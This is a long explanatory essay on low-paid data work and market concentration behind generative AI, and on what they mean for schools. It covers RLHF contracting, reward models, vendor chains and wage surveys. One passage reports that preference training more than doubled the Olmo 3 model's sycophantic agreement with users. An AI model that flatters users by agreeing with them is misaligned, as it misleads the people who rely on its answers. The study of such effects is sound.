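# Labour exploitation and market concentration in generative AI, and what they mean for education

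## The argument and its parts

Critics of generative AI in education make two claims about the AI industry. They say that its models depend on people, mostly in poorer countries, who do tedious and sometimes harmful work for very little money, and that a few large firms in rich countries control the market. They conclude that a school or university that uses these products faces ethical questions beyond cheating and accuracy.

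Such use is common. In *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, written for the polling firm Gallup, Brenan (2026) reports that 59 per cent of K-12 educators (kindergarten to the end of secondary school) used AI tools last year. Of those users, 64 per cent said the tools freed time for the parts of the job that mattered most to them. According to Stanford AI Index figures reported in *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026), four in five American students use AI for schoolwork and half of schools have no policy on it. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) describes educators' use as steady over the past year, so growth may have stopped for now. Any assessment of the argument should include the hours that teachers save, because they would lose some of them if they had a duty to avoid these products.

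### The terms

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or code after training on very large datasets. Most such products rest on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on broad data that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks (Bommasani and colleagues, cited in the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) illustrates the difference between product and model with ChatGPT, the application, and GPT-4, the model at its core. A school may therefore sign a contract with a small educational-software company whose product passes every question to a much larger firm's model, and the school may learn little from the invoice about who made the model or on what terms.

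A data worker labels, writes, ranks, checks or moderates material that developers use to build or run AI systems. Data labelling, or annotation, attaches descriptions, categories or judgements to data so that a model can learn from them. For example, a worker might mark a sentence as angry or draw a line around a pedestrian in a photograph. Content moderation means reviewing material from users or models and deciding whether it breaks a rule. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, also counts people who collect and clean data, and those who test a finished model's answers, as data workers. The work continues after a product goes on sale, since models are used in new situations and their performance drifts.

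The large technology firms rarely employ these people directly. Some work for outsourcing firms (often called BPOs, for business process outsourcing), such as Sama, which has offices in Kenya and Uganda. These firms employ workers, usually at their own sites, to do tasks for clients. Others find tasks through labour platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which are websites or apps that usually treat workers as self-employed and pay them by the task. Many companies are harder to classify. GIZ classes Appen as a platform, while Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, classes it as an outsourcing firm.

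The legal meaning of "platform" is wider than the one used in debates about AI. The International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy*, adopted in June 2026, defines a digital labour platform as any person or company that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work, whether online or in a particular place. This includes platforms for delivery riders as well as data workers. The definition applies whatever the workers' employment status, so a company cannot avoid it by calling them contractors.

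Global South and Global North are loose names for poorer and richer countries. In discussing data work, GIZ uses Global South to mean mainly Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Writers disagree about where China belongs, which will matter for the question of who controls the market. The labels also hide differences within countries. GIZ notes that data workers also live in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, though there they are more often supplementing another income. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI, quoted in Government Technology, refers to disadvantaged communities within the North.

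### An early statement

Sopio Zhgenti and Wayne Holmes combined the two claims in "Generative AI and Education", a short article that Bot Populi published on 24 July 2023, eight months after the launch of ChatGPT. According to Bot Populi, Holmes is an associate professor at University College London who also researches AI and education for the Council of Europe and UNESCO. When the two wrote together again a year later, Zhgenti gave her affiliation as the British Georgian Academy in Tbilisi. Bot Populi describes itself on its *About Us* page as an alternative media platform with a social justice and Global South perspective, founded by seven digital justice organisations in 2018.

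Most of the article concerns other worries, such as errors, bias, opacity and copyright, and the two claims take up a few sentences in a section on data. Zhgenti and Holmes argue that only big companies in the Global North have access to the huge datasets that generative AI requires. Capturing and processing the data can cost millions of dollars a month, so smaller companies, particularly in developing countries, cannot build their own systems, and the result is "market monopolization". They also write that the guardrails meant to stop AI products from generating offensive or harmful material often come at the expense of workers in the Global South, who identify and moderate the outputs for very low wages. This work "can be particularly traumatic and even life-changing", and they expect that it will always be needed.

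Zhgenti and Holmes conclude only that teachers and students should "take into consideration" the human labour and money that the tools require, along with their environmental effects. The Bot Populi article gives no wage figures or market shares, and it does not explain how a school's use of a chatbot bears on labour exploitation or market concentration. Moderation is the only part of data work it discusses. These omissions are not serious in a five-minute read for a general audience, but they left later writers a good deal to fill in.

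In *Exploring the Ethics of Generative AI, Education, and Democracy*, Holmes and Zhgenti (2024) treat labour exploitation and market concentration as matters of justice. They argue that concentration matters because it shifts influence to a few corporations in a few countries and narrows the range of perspectives. On labour, they name OpenAI as the company involved and Africa as the location. They also object to the habit of defining generative AI only as a technology, because this leaves out the developers, funders and policymakers. They recommend a "critical AI literacy" that would equip educators to decide whether to use the tools, as well as how.

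Graham, Alyanak and Valente (2025), of the Oxford Internet Institute, write in *Reflection AI* that adopting AI tools "implicates us in systems of global labour exploitation" and that instructors and institutions have a moral obligation to respond. They want universities to write labour standards into their purchasing rules and to choose suppliers by their scores from Fairwork, a project they work on that rates working conditions. They say little about market concentration. Global Challenges' *AI in Education and Research* connects labour exploitation to the classroom in a single sentence, saying that companies could not sell AI tools to schools without the exploited data workers of poorer countries. One American instructor quoted in *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (2025) wanted everyone to learn about the tools' hidden harms and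 gave "exploiting workers in the training process" as an example.

### The five premises

These writers do not set the argument out in steps, and not all of them accept every part of it. The numbered steps below give it in full. The last is the conclusion, but it is numbered too because people use it as a premise when they argue about what schools should buy or forbid.

1. Generative AI models need large amounts of human work.
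2. Much of that work is exploitative.
3. A few firms in the Global North control the market.
4. When schools and universities adopt generative AI, they support those firms or come to depend on them.
5. Educators and their institutions therefore have duties concerning both the exploitation and the concentration.

The premise that the models need large amounts of human work is factual, but it is vague until someone specifies whether "large" refers to hours, people or a share of developers' costs. It would be false if developers could make equally good models by automatic methods alone, for instance with synthetic (computer-generated) data. GIZ replies that people still have to validate and refine such data. That may be true today but false in a few years. The labour half of the argument would not apply to a future model that needed almost no human labelling, but the products now in classrooms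 would still depend on work that people have already done.

The charge of exploitation mixes fact with moral judgement. Investigators can document pay, hours, contracts and exposure to violent material. But exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, which may happen even when that person agrees and gains, and a wage survey cannot establish what is unfair. Opponents can therefore dispute either the facts or the moral judgement in premise 2, and the companies that answered Silva did both. Appen replied that new pay rates now give all its contributors at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. If that holds generally, it changes the facts. Scale AI made a similar statement about earnings and added that its contributors choose when and how much they work. The force of this second point, which concerns consent, depends on how one defines exploitation. A handful of well-documented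 bad workplaces would prove that exploitation occurs, but to show that it is typical, as the word "much" implies, critics need evidence about the workforce as a whole.

Testing premise 3 requires first deciding which market it refers to, since chips, cloud computing, foundation models, chatbots and educational software each have their own sellers. Within any of these markets, the evidence against control by a few would be many sellers with substantial shares, customers who switch easily, newcomers who survive, or capable models that anyone may download and run. Successful Chinese developers would cast doubt on "in the Global North" but not on "a few". "Monopolization", the word Zhgenti and Holmes used in 2023, is stronger than the argument requires, since a market with five sellers can still be highly concentrated. The objection to concentration also rests on a moral assumption, because a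 market does not wrong anyone merely by having few sellers. Critics therefore need a further reason for concern, and Holmes and Zhgenti appeal to democracy, whereas an economist might look first to prices.

Premise 4 says that education supports the firms or depends on them. A school supports a firm by giving it money, data or a generation of practised users. It depends on a firm when leaving would be hard because lessons, accounts and staff training have grown up around one product. Either can happen without the other. A university might pay for a one-year licence and drop it without difficulty, while a school whose pupils all use a free version pays nothing and could find it very hard to stop. Both are factual claims about causes. The claim of support would weaken if education brought the firms a trivial part of their income and little else of value. The claim of dependence would weaken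 if institutions could change suppliers easily or run their own models, as Graham, Alyanak and Valente suggest a consortium of universities might do.

Premise 5 is the moral one, and it follows from the other four only if we add a principle, such as that whoever knowingly supports a wrong, or benefits from it, must do something about it. The concern about dependence would need a different principle, perhaps that a public institution should keep its freedom to choose on its students' behalf. A reader can accept every factual claim in the argument and still reject these principles, or hold that the duties fall on somebody else. Silva, for example, holds the large technology firms responsible for data workers and asks governments to enforce that responsibility. A reader might also object that a classroom teacher has no say over what the school buys, or that a boycott would take work away from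 people who need it.

Premise 5 also leaves open what the duties are. Telling students about data workers is easy, writing labour standards into contracts is harder, and giving up the products is hardest, so an objection that defeats a duty to give up the products may not affect a duty to tell students about the workers. Graham, Alyanak and Valente admit that students with a deadline may set their scruples aside and that institutions may go on buying from dubious suppliers. These are obstacles to carrying out a duty rather than reasons to deny that it exists, although it would be odd to insist on a duty that hardly anyone could carry out.

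Exploitation and concentration usually appear together in this literature, but neither implies the other. If fifty developers of equal size competed to sell chatbots to schools, each would have reason to cut its costs, and the outsourcing firms bidding for their contracts could pass that pressure on to workers. A monopolist with no rival to undercut it could afford to pay its moderators generously, and might do so to keep experienced staff or avoid bad publicity. Data collection and labelling is a fragmented field, with almost 500 companies by a count Silva cites, yet Silva still reports low pay and insecure contracts there. Silva also argues that a few very large clients press these suppliers on price. That would make concentration among buyers one cause of workers' low pay, but this is a separate factual claim that needs its own evidence.

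The critics' case is therefore two arguments that share premise 4. One goes from the need for human work, through exploitation, to duties towards data workers. The other goes from control of the market to duties about whom education relies on. Refuting one does not refute the other. The remedies are also separate. If every data worker received a living wage (enough for a decent basic standard of living), schools would still depend just as much on the same firms. A school that moved its contract to a small local supplier might still be using a model that had needed the same kind of labour.

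## What data workers do and who hires them

Following one chatbot through its development makes it easier to judge whether generative AI needs large amounts of human work. People do some of this work before training, a good deal while developers turn the raw model into an assistant, and the rest for as long as the product is on sale.

### From raw text to a finished chatbot

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. People collect, transcribe and clean material for AI systems, but they don't label that large body of text word by word. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) lists transcribing audio and video, describing images and labelling text among the tasks that Egyptian platform workers do. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate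 that preparing and evaluating data takes up to 80 per cent of the time on an AI project. The estimate is for machine learning in general, and salaried engineers presumably do part of that work.

The model that comes out of this stage continues a text instead of answering a question. Asked for the capital of France, it might add questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. For the first models, the contractors had to write the questions too, because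 OpenAI's customers seldom typed instructions into the older system. The resulting dataset had about 13,000 prompts with written answers.

The contractors then ranked answers written by models, which is easier than writing good answers. They also marked whether an answer contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group or gave harmful advice. OpenAI had earlier asked them whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody might use the text.

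Labels of this kind can also train a safety filter, a separate program that estimates whether new text belongs to a forbidden category and blocks it if so. The filter learns from examples of the forbidden material, so somebody has to read them. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) cites a Time magazine investigation that found Sama's employees in Kenya reviewed and classified disturbing content to train ChatGPT's systems. Zhgenti and Holmes described similar work in 2023.

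Testing continues after release. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man called John who worked for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. He asked AI systems questions and judged whether the replies were correct, concise and suitable. Other testers try to make a chatbot give instructions for violence or self-harm. Moderators also continue to review content, and developers can use their decisions to train the next automatic filter.

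### How a ranking becomes a score

Workers cannot grade every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers workers would prefer. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number.

Suppose a worker sees answers A and B and prefers A. If the reward model gives them the scores r_A and r_B, its predicted probability that the worker prefers A is

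1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the worker's actual choice. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 0.8 and the model gives A a probability of 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the worker chose A, and 1.17 if the worker chose B, which had a probability of only 0.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss, so it widens A's lead slightly if the worker chose A and shifts the scores more strongly towards B if the worker chose B.

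This process discards much of what workers think about the answers. Some vendors and developers let workers rate how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* developers usually keep only which answer won. Workers also disagree with one another. OpenAI's contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time, so for roughly one pair in four a different worker would have trained the model to favour the other answer.

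OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers to each. Four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT on another 31,000 prompts that no worker had labelled. The reward model scored InstructGPT's answers, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely while keeping InstructGPT close to its starting point. The judgements of about 40 people thus influenced how the model answered everyone who used it later.

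### Down the contracting chain

AI companies that want rankings usually buy them from vendors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions full of special cases, and the data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, with the early batches used for calibration. A serious effort costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and vendors plan weeks or months ahead which workers will go to which client. The vendor may employ the workers itself, hand the tasks to an outsourcing firm or post them on a platform.

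Google's subcontracting chain in the United States has been unusually visible. According to The Nation (2025), about 1,400 people rated material for Google under a contract with GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Staffing agencies hired some of these raters and took a cut of their wages, so two companies stood between these raters and Google. AFP reports that almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic in September 2025, after several of them complained about differences in pay.

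Microsoft runs its own task site, the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), but workers reach it through Clickworker, Appen or OneForma, which handle registration, payment and support. Workers therefore have to take complaints about badly designed tasks to a company that did not design them.

Silva found at least 30 such intermediaries in the public record for five large American firms. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The numbers may well be higher, since Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Vendors generally depend more on their clients than their clients depend on them. A single client may account for between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, while the client keeps several vendors and can move work among them. Google had brought in about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue before it ended their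 contract in 2024, and Appen then cut at least 100 employees. It is unknown how many of Appen's self-employed contributors lost work.

In 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI. Google withdrew its business, and a month later Scale AI cut 200 full-time employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale AI told Silva that no evidence linked Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities, but the order of events suggests some connection between the investment and the job losses.

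Smaller organisations can also buy data work. Amazon's cloud customers, including public bodies, can order human review of data from Mechanical Turk or from vendors in Amazon's online marketplace. Amazon checks these vendors' cybersecurity and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no sign that it checks labour conditions. A university that builds its own AI tool this way could buy data work without speaking to a data-work company.

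### Three forms of hiring

Workers at outsourcing sites have an employer, a manager and, usually, a contract. Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 current and former data workers, nearly all of them content moderators and most of them in Kenya. Of the 67 who said where they worked, 37 worked only on site and three only from home. One manager had to enforce a quota of 50 tasks a day. The jobs were steadier than platform work but seldom lasted. Of the 63 who described their contracts, 20 had terms of under six months, 14 had terms of over a year, and seven had no contract.

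Platform workers register, pass a test and wait for tasks. They can usually choose their hours, which many value, but the platform promises no work, and pay may depend on the client accepting the result. Investigative journalists Kathryn Cleary and Marché Arends spent about a year studying how one platform, Mindrift, a subsidiary of the data company Toloka, recruits. GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype* describes how they collected 5,770 Mindrift job advertisements. Only 144 distinct jobs remained after they grouped advertisements with identical requirements and descriptions. Most of the workers they interviewed had waited months for a first task. Cleary and Arends suspect that mass recruitment helps a platform impress clients with the size of its workforce. Their Tech Policy Press article, *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers*,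 reports a similar pattern at Outlier, which had more than 42,000 jobs on LinkedIn on one day in May 2025.

Clients hire specialists through expert marketplaces such as Mercor, which match people who have a degree or a profession with tasks that call for it, like checking a proof or a piece of code. Silva groups Mercor with the crowdwork platforms, and its workers may have much the same legal position as other crowdworkers. But specialists are harder to replace. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, buyers have to book work on mathematics and coding weeks ahead, which suggests that qualified people are scarce.

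Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, argue that tasks that need rare knowledge will pay a premium, while simple ones will pay close to what unskilled labour earns anywhere in the world. But Joan Kinyua of Kenya's Data Labelers Association told Cleary and Arends that annotators with PhDs get the same pay as everybody else: "You can have a PhD, but you're doing annotation." Both may be right if workers with doctorates earn the premium only on tasks that require one.

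### Tracing the chain in Africa

Between August 2024 and March 2025, the African Content Moderators Union and PersonalData.IO, a data-rights organisation in Switzerland, mapped the industry because the buyers would not name their suppliers. Union members listed companies they knew from experience, including some that had changed their names, and the group then searched corporate websites for their headquarters, offices and clients.

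The map shows 17 firms. Six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe. Ten of the 17 operate in Africa, and together they cover 43 of its 55 countries. But a company's presence in a country does not establish how much data work it does there, if any. The union pointed out that many sites call themselves call centres and mix data work with customer service.

Pidoux and colleagues conclude that data work flows from the Global South to the Global North, but they had information on clients for only seven firms. Some of those clients fit their conclusion. Hugo has worked for Google, and Sigma AI for Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. But Realm Digital's clients include two African companies, Standard Bank and Vodacom.

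In the second project, five former workers, three from Teleperformance and two from Sama, asked for the files the companies held on them. The GDPR, the European data-protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that this right extends to workers in Africa if their employer is established in the European Union or moves personal data into or out of it. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has an office in the Netherlands.

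Getting the documents took months. Teleperformance made its former workers use an online form connected to a no-reply address, and once sent a link that did not work. It told one of them that it had deleted appraisals, attendance records and much else. Sama handed over more, though it left a page out of one worker's non-disclosure agreement until the worker asked again. Four of the five workers eventually obtained a contract or letter of appointment, and the two from Sama also got their non-disclosure agreements.

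The documents help explain why this workforce is so hard to see. Teleperformance hired one worker as a "Swahili customer service representative" and described the job orally as translation. The worker then moderated content and trained new recruits, and was exposed to potentially traumatic material. One Sama worker's list of duties included helping "our community" and handling reports of abuse but did not mention content moderation. Sama's non-disclosure agreement covered information about employees and the company's operations and bound workers for five years after they left.

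A sample of five people who had already spoken out in public cannot show how common such terms are. But the companies supplied the documents, so they can't easily dispute the wording. The survey of 81 people is weaker evidence about the industry, because the union sent it to its own network and 67 of the respondents were no longer in work.

### Who does the work, and where

Raymond and colleagues surveyed several hundred Egyptian data workers who find tasks online. About 76 per cent were men, 74 per cent were between 18 and 34, and 60 per cent had a science or technical degree. They spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on platforms, and nearly half had another job, but three in four relied on the platforms to help pay their bills. Microsoft's UHRS was the site they had used most.

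Raymond and colleagues define data work broadly. Their respondents' tasks included watching videos, clicking "like" and creating fake engagement on social media. Such activity may feed recommendation systems, but it has little to do with chatbots, so the survey cannot be taken to describe the people who train generative AI.

Reporting from Kenya suggests that Chinese companies also buy data work there, so not all the buyers are in the Global North. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*, the news site Rest of World found that middlemen recruited students and graduates through Google Forms, organised them in WhatsApp groups and paid them over the mobile service M-Pesa. The workers had no contracts, and many did not know which company they were working for. Each classified up to 26,000 video clips a day in shifts of up to 12 hours, which leaves less than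 two seconds per clip. If a team missed its quota, everyone in it could lose the job. These accounts come from interviews, and the sorted clips may be used for products quite different from chatbots. Still, the accounts show that scrutiny of American firms and their established vendors can miss part of the trade.

Rich countries have data workers too. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report published in September 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Their median paid working week was 29 hours. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Just over half believed they were training AI to replace other workers. The report concludes that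 the poor conditions known from the Global South are also widespread in American data work. A union campaigning on the issue ran the survey, and 160 people are too few to describe a national workforce, but the survey does show that data work is not confined to poor countries.

Critics usually claim that data work happens mostly, rather than only, in the Global South. This is plausible because vendors recruit worldwide and wages are lower there. But none of these studies compares numbers across countries, so the claim remains an inference.

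### How many people, and whether they are still needed

Estimates of the number of data workers are rough. AlgorithmWatch writes that hundreds of thousands of people do AI training, and Cleary and Arends give the same order of magnitude. Amazon advertises more than 500,000 contractors on Mechanical Turk alone. Raymond and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate in the millions, but it covers the wider category of online gig work.

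Adding such figures together would be a mistake, because one person may have accounts on four platforms and another may have registered last year and never received a task. Some workers are also missed, since a moderator whose job title is customer service representative will not appear in any count of data workers. Pidoux and colleagues found no official statistics on data workers in Africa. The safest estimate is probably that hundreds of thousands of people do some of this work, though a broad definition could put the number in the millions. Neither figure separates work on generative AI from work on self-driving cars or online advertising.

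These sources also don't track the number over time, so whether machines are replacing data workers has to be inferred from how developers now build their models.

Among models whose makers publish their methods, the shift away from human-made training data is large. Soon after ChatGPT's release, some of the best sets of example answers were written by people and had as few as 10,000 entries. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, large synthetic sets now work best for most tasks. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million example answers, mostly from other models. In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer, so people don't have to rank the model's responses.

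In at least one prominent case, models have also replaced workers in ranking answers. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 trained it directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two blocks of 125,000 pairs each, none of which required a worker to compare answers. In the first, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote every rejected answer, so a rule determined the choice. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) justifies the method by arguing that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either is. As a side effect, the rate at which the model sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled at this stage, though the comparison does not show that human rankings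 would have avoided this.

People may also stay involved in data annotation but do less of it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes a shift from writing labels to checking machine-proposed ones. Checkers tend to accept plausible suggestions, and when a dataset has millions of entries, they can check only a sample. One worker can then cover far more data than before, but has less influence over what the data contains.

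Ansari and colleagues argue that AI will always need human data labour. In their model, AI capability k changes from one period to the next as k′ = (1 − δ)k + ηL, where L is human data labour, η is its productivity and δ is the share of capability that decays as tasks, standards and circumstances change. If δ is above zero, some labour must always go into replacing lost capability, and they put this share at 5 to 7 per cent of all labour in the long run. But the equation includes no other source of capability, so they are assuming that AI-generated feedback cannot replace what is lost, which is the point in dispute. Ansari also has an interest in the answer because he heads micro1, a company that sells human data. The model's more useful prediction is that people with rare knowledge will remain in demand, rather than those doing standard tasks. The long lead times for mathematics and coding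 data are consistent with this.

The video sorting in Kenya shows that routine labelling still employed people in 2025. The open projects may not reflect what large companies do, because small teams often use AI feedback when they lack the money or contacts to buy human rankings. The newest commercial models are the most likely to be behind a school's chatbot, but only the companies that make them know how they balance human and machine judgements.

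## How data workers are paid and why pay is low

Platforms price most data work by the task, so workers have to calculate their own hourly wage. The result is usually lower than the advertised rate suggests, because clients reject some of the work, finding tasks takes time, and self-employed people cover their own expenses:

effective hourly wage = (accepted tasks × rate − costs) / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

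Unpaid hours include time spent searching for tasks, reading instructions, taking qualification tests and chasing missing payments. Workers also pay for internet access, electricity and equipment, and sometimes pay a commission. Fiverr, a freelance site that now also offers data services for AI, takes 20 per cent of every transaction, according to a Kenyan worker whom Fairwork (2025) interviewed for its ratings of online work platforms.

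Suppose a client pays $0.05 a task and a worker completes 60 tasks an hour for 40 hours a week. The client rejects 10 per cent of the tasks, and the worker spends another 8.5 hours on unpaid activities and $6 on expenses.

| | Weekly earnings | Weekly hours | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal rate | $120 | 40 | $3.00 |
| After rejected tasks | $108 | 40 | $2.70 |
| After unpaid hours | $108 | 48.5 | $2.23 |
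| After costs | $102 | 48.5 | $2.10 |

The unpaid hours reduce the wage more than the rejections and expenses combined. The client would have to pay about seven cents a task, 40 per cent more than the original price, for this worker to actually earn $3.00 an hour.

Actual earnings can be much less regular than this. Alejandra, a Peruvian who worked for Appen, told Fairwork that she aimed to make $10 to $15 in a day of six to nine hours, including time spent on unpaid training and tests. Her target works out at $1.10 to $2.50 an hour, but on some days she made only $1 or $3. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes people in Brazil who checked posts for Meta through Appen at about $0.10 each. They had to check 40 posts an hour and received $3.50 for a completed hour, though in many cases they received nothing.

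Some disagreements between companies and workers about pay may come from how task prices are set. A company can set a price by dividing an hourly target by the number of tasks it expects a worker to finish in an hour. Anyone who works more slowly or waits between tasks then earns less than the target, even though the company has described its rates accurately. But this doesn't explain the conflicting accounts of pay at Scale AI, which says it pays at least the local minimum wage. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP story published by Dawn, reports that Scale AI's subsidiary Remotasks pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. That is hard to reconcile with the company's statement. Slow work and waiting could not reasonably account for so large a gap, so either one of the accounts is wrong or they describe very different tasks.

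### A survey of Kenyan data workers

In June 2026, WageIndicator, an organisation that collects data on wages around the world, published a survey of data workers' pay conducted with Kenya's Data Labelers Association. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) calls the results preliminary. Fifty-seven people completed the survey, which took place during mass layoffs, after Meta ended its contract with the outsourcing firm Sama. Similar numbers of women and men took part. Their average age was about 27, and most had a bachelor's degree.

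In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 Kenyan shillings (about $170) from their main platform or outsourcing firm, and men earned 26,107 shillings (about $200). At 45 hours a week, $200 a month is roughly a dollar an hour.

Kenya's minimum wage does not cover this work, so WageIndicator compared earnings with the minimum for similar jobs. It found that 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least that much, although the women's average monthly earnings were 16 per cent lower than the men's. Part of that gap probably reflects hours rather than rates. WageIndicator adjusted the comparison with the minimum wage for hours worked but did not adjust the monthly averages, and a few men with very long hours raised the men's average. However, Joan Kinyua, the association's president, says that women can earn far less than men for work of high quality.

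WageIndicator also used a higher benchmark, the Living Tariff, which is what self-employed people need to charge to cover their living costs and work costs such as insurance, internet access and power. Only two in ten men and none of the women earned that much. The companies and their critics may therefore both be right about Kenya, since most of these workers earned at least the legal minimum for comparable jobs but still could not cover their costs.

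Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month. Women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month, and 28 per cent of men reported unpaid activities such as administration, training and dealing with potential clients. Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting. Nine in ten worried about their future, though WageIndicator notes that the layoffs may have raised that figure.

The survey's 57 respondents cannot represent all of Kenya's data workers. If about half of them were men, the margin of error on the 72 per cent figure would be around 17 percentage points even in a random sample. But the respondents volunteered through an association that campaigns for better conditions. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer, while those with the worst jobs may have had no time or feared losing their work. The survey is useful mainly because it separates the legal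 minimum from a living income, which many accounts of low pay do not.

### Surveys in other countries

Critics most often quote an older figure, an average of $2.15 an hour for data work on microtask platforms. *Reflection AI*, by Fairwork researchers, takes it from the project's 2023 survey of 752 online workers in 94 countries. The paper also reports that online workers spent an average of 8.5 hours a week on unpaid activities, and that 27 per cent of the microtask data workers had gone unpaid for some of their work. Outsource Accelerator, a trade news site, instead gives 26.8 per cent as the share of working time that went unpaid. That is plausible, since it would make the average working week about 32 hours. Fairwork's researchers should know their own data best, but the 27 per cent is less certain than the other two figures.

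Fairwork's newer survey covers 776 workers in 100 countries and ran from February 2024 to January 2025. About 31 per cent had experienced non-payment and 38 per cent late payment, and only 35 per cent felt secure about their earnings all or most of the time. Online work was the main source of income for 58 per cent. When Fairwork asked which rights mattered most, the most common answer, given by a third of the 448 who replied, was receiving at least the local minimum wage. The sample included translators and designers as well as data workers, and Fairwork does not present it as representative, so the rise in non-payment from 27 to 31 per cent does not show that conditions worsened.

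The evidence on Latin America is thinner. For *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) asked 30 data annotators about their work between May and August 2025. Mushro, who works at both a Catalan university and the data company Sapien AI, argues that women carry a "triple burden" of unpaid care, economic insecurity and unpredictable platform work. She describes María, a mother of two in Caracas who logs on to Remotasks at four in the morning because the tasks may be gone 15 minutes later. María can in theory choose her hours, but in practice she has to keep checking her screen between caring for her child and her mother.

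Of Mushro's respondents, 71.4 per cent had two or more jobs, and half said they received payment only sometimes or infrequently. Women named low pay and the lack of benefits as their main difficulties, followed by the irregular supply of work. Neither the 71.4 per cent nor the 68.8 per cent who were women is a whole number of people out of 30, so some respondents must have skipped these questions. Mushro recruited people through online communities and by asking participants to pass the survey on. Several of the women reported no discrimination on the platforms, and the sample is too small to establish a pay gap between men and women. The survey does help to explain why women with caring duties take the work despite the pay.

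These surveys ask different people about different jobs, so their results can't be meaningfully averaged. Together, they make it likely that routine data work in poorer countries often pays between one and a few dollars an hour, and that irregular work and missing payments matter almost as much as the hourly rate. Researchers and campaigners offer four main explanations for low pay: a surplus of workers with few other jobs available, competition between countries, the terms that large clients impose, and monopsony. Several of these may apply at once.

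### Many applicants and few other jobs

The simplest explanation for low pay is that many people want the work and have few alternatives. According to GIZ, limited job markets, high youth unemployment and weak legal protection encourage companies to outsource data work to the Global South.

Venezuelans became some of the data-work industry's most important workers while their country's economy was collapsing. Julián Posada, a sociologist at Yale University, argues in his book *Platform Extractivism* (2026) that the platforms profit from economic crisis and insecure work. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that research on online work in general had found many workers in countries with large outsourcing industries, such as India and the Philippines. Then a colleague, Florian Schmidt, analysed visits to data-work sites and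 found a surprising amount of traffic from Venezuela. Posada began his research in 2019 and had to collect his data online because of the pandemic.

The timing supports the explanation, since an economic collapse makes a few dollars from abroad more attractive without making people better at labelling images. Website traffic is weaker evidence about pay, because it shows that many Venezuelans looked for the work but not how far their arrival lowered the price of a task.

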